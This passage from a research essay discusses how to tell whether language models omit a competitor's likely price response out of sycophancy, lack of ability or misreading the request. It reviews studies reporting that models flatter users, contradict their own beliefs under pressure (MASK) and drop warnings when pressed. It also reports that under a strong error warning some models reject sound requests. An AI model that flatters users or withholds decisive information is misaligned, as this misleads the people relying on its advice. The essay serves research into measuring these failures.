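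The researchers also need enough answers to each version. With 100 answers per version, the 30-point gap between the user's plan and the stranger's has a margin of error of about 13 points. With 20, the margin is about 29 points, nearly as large as the gap.

A very low starting rate can hide sycophancy. If a model mentions the rival in only 3% of answers about a stranger's plan, presenting the plan as the user's own can't lower the rate by more than 3 points. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in measuring agreement. GPT-4.1 gave in to false pressure less often than o3 (13% versus 18%), but it already agreed so often that it had little room to agree more.

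### Changing who owns the plan

The ownership test follows from what sycophancy means. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) points out that sycophancy is usually defined causally, as the claim that the same model would have answered differently if the user had taken a different stance. Its score compares how much a model agrees with a claim when the user's wording favours that claim and when the wording favours the opposite. A score near zero means the user's stance made little or no difference.

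The shop question can be rewritten so that the user wants the plan to fail: "The other shop is planning to cut its price to $9. Will that work for them?" A sycophantic model should then exaggerate the danger of a price match, whereas a model that is only more critical of strangers' plans should treat this one like any other stranger's.

Christian and Mazor obtained a neutral baseline by relabeling the user's side and the other side with random letters, as in "Person D" and "Person Q". Asking the model to be neutral was less reliable. When they told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it became biased against the user, so those answers don't show what it would have said if it hadn't known which side was the user's.

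A model that answers different owners differently isn't necessarily trying to please them. An owner presumably knows his market, so the model might take his confidence as evidence that the rival won't respond. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this possibility on two versions of GPT-5.6 and on Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took factual questions that the models answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim.

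The models followed the user's unsupported claim more often than a neutral third party's, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than the user. When the user and the credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. It also made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer. If the models had been seeking approval, we would expect them to defer less when the user couldn't see the answer.

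Approval could matter more for advice than it did here, because an owner hopes to hear that his plan will work, while someone asking a multiple-choice question has little stake in the answer. Both versions also included an instruction that only factual correctness counted, which may have made the model less likely to try to please the user. Researchers testing the price cut should include a version in which only an independent reviewer sees the advice, and should include the same claims about the rival in every version.

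Shapira and colleagues also found that models which resisted the user tended to resist good evidence. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rates were 27% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct. A model that scores well on an ownership test may therefore just be one that rarely changes its answer, even when it should. For example, if the owner reports that the rival has closed for renovations, a good adviser should drop the warning about a price match.

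### Asking from the rival's side

Researchers can also ask the model to decide as the other shop's owner, using the same sales figures as before: "You charge $10 and each unit costs you $6. The shop across the street has just cut its price to $9. What do you do?" If the model matches the cut here but never mentions that possibility when it advises the first owner, it can work out the best response, and the omission has another cause.

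This version has its own weaknesses. A model may choose what it would do itself, which isn't always what a human shopkeeper would do. And if the rival is the user and writes "I'm tempted to ignore them", a sycophantic model may agree with him, so the question should give facts and no preferences.

Taking another person's perspective helps some models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) used a two-stage prompt that first filters a story down to one character's perspective. The prompt raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 40.5% to 45.6% on questions about stories with several characters. Showing the model example questions with answers raised its accuracy much further, to 60.4%, so a poor result when a model is asked to reason from the rival's side wouldn't prove that it lacks the ability.

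If an outside record exists, researchers can use it in place of the rival's account. Zhang and colleagues compared legal advice with the court's findings to tell apart a model that adopted the client's supported claims and one that invented support for him. Judged against the client's story alone, both kinds of advice could look competent.

### Comparing advice with the model's own belief

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts agreement with a false claim as sycophantic only if the model gives the right answer to a neutral prompt. This excludes cases where the model agrees because it can't produce the right answer.

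Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use the same idea to separate dishonesty from inaccuracy. Their method has three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates pressure to make a false statement, such as a request for misleading publicity.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally several times, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief.
3. Compare the statement with the belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy.

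Ten leading models of the time contradicted their own beliefs in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of test cases. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily give answers that match its beliefs.

The benchmark deliberately excludes omissions, which are the main concern here. Its method can detect a contradiction, such as a model telling the owner that a match is 10% likely when it believes the chance is 70%. If the model never mentions the rival, the method has no statement to compare with the model's belief.

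To extend the method to omissions, researchers would have to decide which beliefs the advice should include. The price-cut example suggests including any belief that would reverse the recommendation. The cut pays off only if the chance that the rival matches it is below about 42%, so a model that believes the chance is 70% must mention the rival. A model that believes the chance is 10% can recommend the cut without a warning because, even if its estimate is wrong, it hasn't withheld anything that would change its advice.

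### Knowing something and using it

Saxena and colleagues tested directly whether models use what they know. For each short story, they asked what a character knew or felt, what the character would do, and whether the character's behaviour made sense. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, even though the stories included no user for it to please.

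Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. A score of 28.9% means the model usually chose the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted behaviour as if the characters knew everything the reader did. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised the score to 63.2%, a large improvement but only 13 points above guessing.

Saxena and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a recovery. It shows that the model can do better than it usually does, but the reminder or examples may have supplied something the model lacked. If the model doesn't recover, researchers may have tried the wrong kind of help. Giving Llama examples with answers raised its score on behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its score on judging that behaviour from 26.2% to 14.0%.

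*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* found a similar gap in negotiation, and *EnactToM* (2026) found one among agents that complete tasks together in a simulated environment. Several models did substantially better on direct questions about what other agents knew than on tasks that required using that knowledge. The 90% on direct questions in the invented test is therefore only weak evidence that the advice will be good.

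### Did the user ask for a judgement?

The best evidence that these failures come from how models read the request is their performance on tasks that contain mistakes. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models maths problems with flawed premises. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German, but a later sentence gives the figure as 20%. Without being told to check for errors, the models pointed out between 4.0% and 40.5% of the flaws. When told to check, they pointed out between 53.5% and 77.9%. OpenAI's o4-mini improved the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%.

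Some reasoning models identified a contradiction while working on the problem but left it out of their answers, possibly because they interpreted the request as asking only for a number. A shop owner who asks for a slogan could get only a slogan for the same reason.

But telling a model to find errors can make it report errors that aren't there. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PremiseSQL*, measured this with 1,800 flawed requests for information from a database and the 1,800 sound requests they were derived from. They compared 16 models under three prompts: an ordinary one, one with a warning that the request might contain errors, and one with a statement that it did. The table shows three of the models.

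| Model | Flaws noticed, ordinary prompt | Flaws noticed, "may contain errors" | Flaws noticed, "contains errors" | Sound requests accepted as valid, "may" | Sound requests accepted as valid, "contains" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 67% | 85% | 87% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 71% | 92% | 99% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42% | 72% | 93% | 91% | 32% |

With the mild warning, Gemini found more than twice as many flaws and still accepted nearly every sound request. We would expect this if it could already find the flaws but didn't treat checking for them as part of the task. The stronger warning made GPT-6.1 Sol reject most of the sound requests, so its 93% score partly reflects a tendency to go along with the prompt.

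A test of the price cut should therefore request judgement in a mild sentence and include plans that deserve approval. If the request also makes the model warn about the rival with the $8 cost, it has made the model more pessimistic without improving its advice. One sentence may also help less with strategic advice than it did with databases, because noticing a contradiction in a prompt may be easier than noticing that someone outside the prompt will react.

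### Separate weights for informing and pleasing

Even a model that knows the right answer has to decide how to put it. Cognitive scientists describe this choice with equations in which a speaker balances several goals. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, applied one such theory of polite speech to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It gives each possible remark a total value of

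*ω*<sub>inf</sub>*U*<sub>inf</sub> + *ω*<sub>soc</sub>*U*<sub>soc</sub> + *ω*<sub>pre</sub>*U*<sub>pre</sub>.

*U*<sub>inf</sub> measures how well the remark conveys the truth, calculated as the logarithm of the probability that the listener will come to believe the truth. *U*<sub>soc</sub> measures how good the remark makes the listener feel, and *U*<sub>pre</sub> measures how well it presents the speaker as having a particular balance of honesty and kindness. Each *ω* is the weight the speaker gives to the corresponding goal.

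An invented example, which leaves out *U*<sub>pre</sub> for simplicity, shows how the weights could produce an omission. Suppose the model knows that the rival will match the price cut and considers three remarks.

| Remark | Chance the owner grasps the truth | Value for informing | Value for pleasing | Total, weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
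| "They will match you" | 80% | −0.22 | 0 | **−0.18** | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| "They might respond" | 40% | −0.92 | 1 | −0.53 | **0.04** | 0.42 |
| No mention of the rival | 10% | −2.30 | 2 | −1.44 | −0.15 | **0.71** |

As a model gives more weight to pleasing the user, its best response changes from a clear warning to a vague one and then to silence, even though its knowledge stays the same. With a capability limit, the model would instead have the wrong belief to convey.

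In the real experiment, the models had to choose what someone would say about a friend's cake, poem or presentation. The prompt gave the speaker's true opinion as a rating from one to five stars and offered eight phrases, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers then calculated which weights best explained the choices. Since the prompt supplied the true opinion, a model's inability to judge a cake couldn't affect the result.

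When Murthy and colleagues told the models to make the other person feel good, all the models put little weight on informing and a lot on appearing kind. The researchers suggest that this pattern could identify sycophancy, but they didn't test whether it appears in models that became sycophantic through training.

The same study also found that varying thinking time doesn't show which explanation is right. With a small reasoning budget, models without special instructions presented themselves as more honest, but models instructed to please shifted further towards the sycophantic pattern. A model that mentions the rival more often when it thinks for longer could have become better at predicting the match or more willing to report it.

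To apply the method to strategic advice, researchers would need a set of possible remarks about the rival and a measure of what owners conclude from each one. The method works with eight short phrases, but a page of business advice has too many alternatives to list, and people may disagree about what it implies.

### Sycophancy, kindness and different kinds of agreement

A test can also wrongly count kindness as sycophancy. An adviser can tell the owner that his worry about falling sales is understandable and still advise him not to cut the price. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) notes that a model can validate or praise a user without changing its underlying judgement.

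*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sycophancy and empathy separately. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, talked to simulated users who kept pressing for a particular answer. Under a prompt that put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy failures fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy failures to 24.9% without making the model less empathetic, but it would rank below the accuracy-first prompt on a test that measured only sycophancy.

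To judge how serious a sycophantic answer is, the researchers find the sentence that most favours the user and imagine deleting it. If the recommendation stays the same, the failure is mild. The reverse test would work for omissions. A researcher would add "The other shop will probably match you" to the advice and check whether the recommendation still makes sense. If it doesn't, the omission was serious.

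Pulipaka and colleagues also found that 94% of the sycophancy failures their judge cited came after the model's first reply. The invented test covers only one answer, so it would miss a model that warns the owner about his rival and then drops the warning when he objects.

Agreement may have several causes. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) used prompts to make the model Gemma-2 agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. A classifier given only the answers identified the type 57.8% of the time, while one given the model's internal activity separated the types perfectly. But the researchers had created the types with different prompts, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the prompts. The types remained separable when only the situation differed, which partly addresses this objection but doesn't show that ordinary sycophancy falls into these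 three types.

### Which explanations fit the earlier findings?

Few of the earlier studies included all the versions needed for this test, but their results still fit some explanations better than others. A capability limit could explain why Llama 3.3 played GENSTRAT's card games no better after learning its opponent's whole strategy. It could also explain why the models that overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles did so even when researchers asked directly for a prediction. It doesn't fit the results for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which responded almost perfectly to the opponent's strategy once they knew it.

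In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2 sometimes predicted that its opponent would exploit restraint and stayed restrained anyway, which fits a failure to use knowledge. The same failure could explain why models in Romasanta and colleagues' study recommended differentiation to nearly every company. But the researchers didn't ask the models how competitors would respond, so a capability limit is also possible.

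Sycophancy is consistent with the behavior of the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, since its arguments changed with the user's leaning. It fits less well with the behavior of the customer-service models that didn't mention a mistake, because they mentioned it more often when the customer insisted. How these models interpreted the request may better explain the omission.

The car negotiation shows that a model can fail to use what it knows even when it has no user to please. A model might treat whoever is writing to it as its user and try to please them, but in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Qwen accommodated the other side only when it was the seller. General agreeableness therefore doesn't explain Qwen's behaviour, though it could explain that of DeepSeek-R1, which was accommodating in both roles. Qwen may have learned from its training text that sellers accommodate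 customers and customers drive hard bargains.

### When several causes combine

The split into 30, 30 and 10 points doesn't show how much the advice would improve if a company fixed one cause. Suppose the causes act one after another. The model can predict the match in 90% of cases. It mentions the match unprompted in two thirds of those cases when the plan is a stranger's, and half of those mentions remain when the plan is the user's. The model therefore mentions the match in 0.9 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 30% of cases when the plan is the user's, the same result as before.

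| What the company fixes | How often the model mentions the match to the owner | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.9 × 2/3 = 60% | 30 points |
| Failure to volunteer the prediction | 0.9 × 1/2 = 45% | 15 points |
| Capability limit | 2/3 × 1/2 = 33% | 3 points |

The improvements total only 48 of the 70 points by which the model falls short, because each remaining cause still filters out some of the warnings. To check whether the causes' effects multiply like this, researchers could have the model list everyone who might react before it advises the owner on his own plan. Assuming this fully fixes the failure to volunteer predictions, the warning rate should rise to about 45% if the effects multiply and to 60% if they add up.

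Averages can also hide a mix of biases in different directions, such as GPT-4.1's bias against the user in a minority of Christian and Mazor's disputes. If a model overstates the rival's response for half of its users' plans and understates it for the other half, the average may show no effect of ownership. Researchers should therefore compare the versions plan by plan.

Training for approval could also produce an omission that the ownership test can't detect. If raters dislike warnings about competitors, a model may learn to leave competitors out of all its business advice, including advice about a stranger's plan. Researchers using the test would then mistake a learned preference for pleasing answers for a failure to use knowledge. They could check for this by repeating the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training, much as Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how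 agreement changed under different grading instructions. If later copies mention the rival less often to everyone but still answer the direct question accurately, training has probably taught the model to leave the prediction out of its advice.
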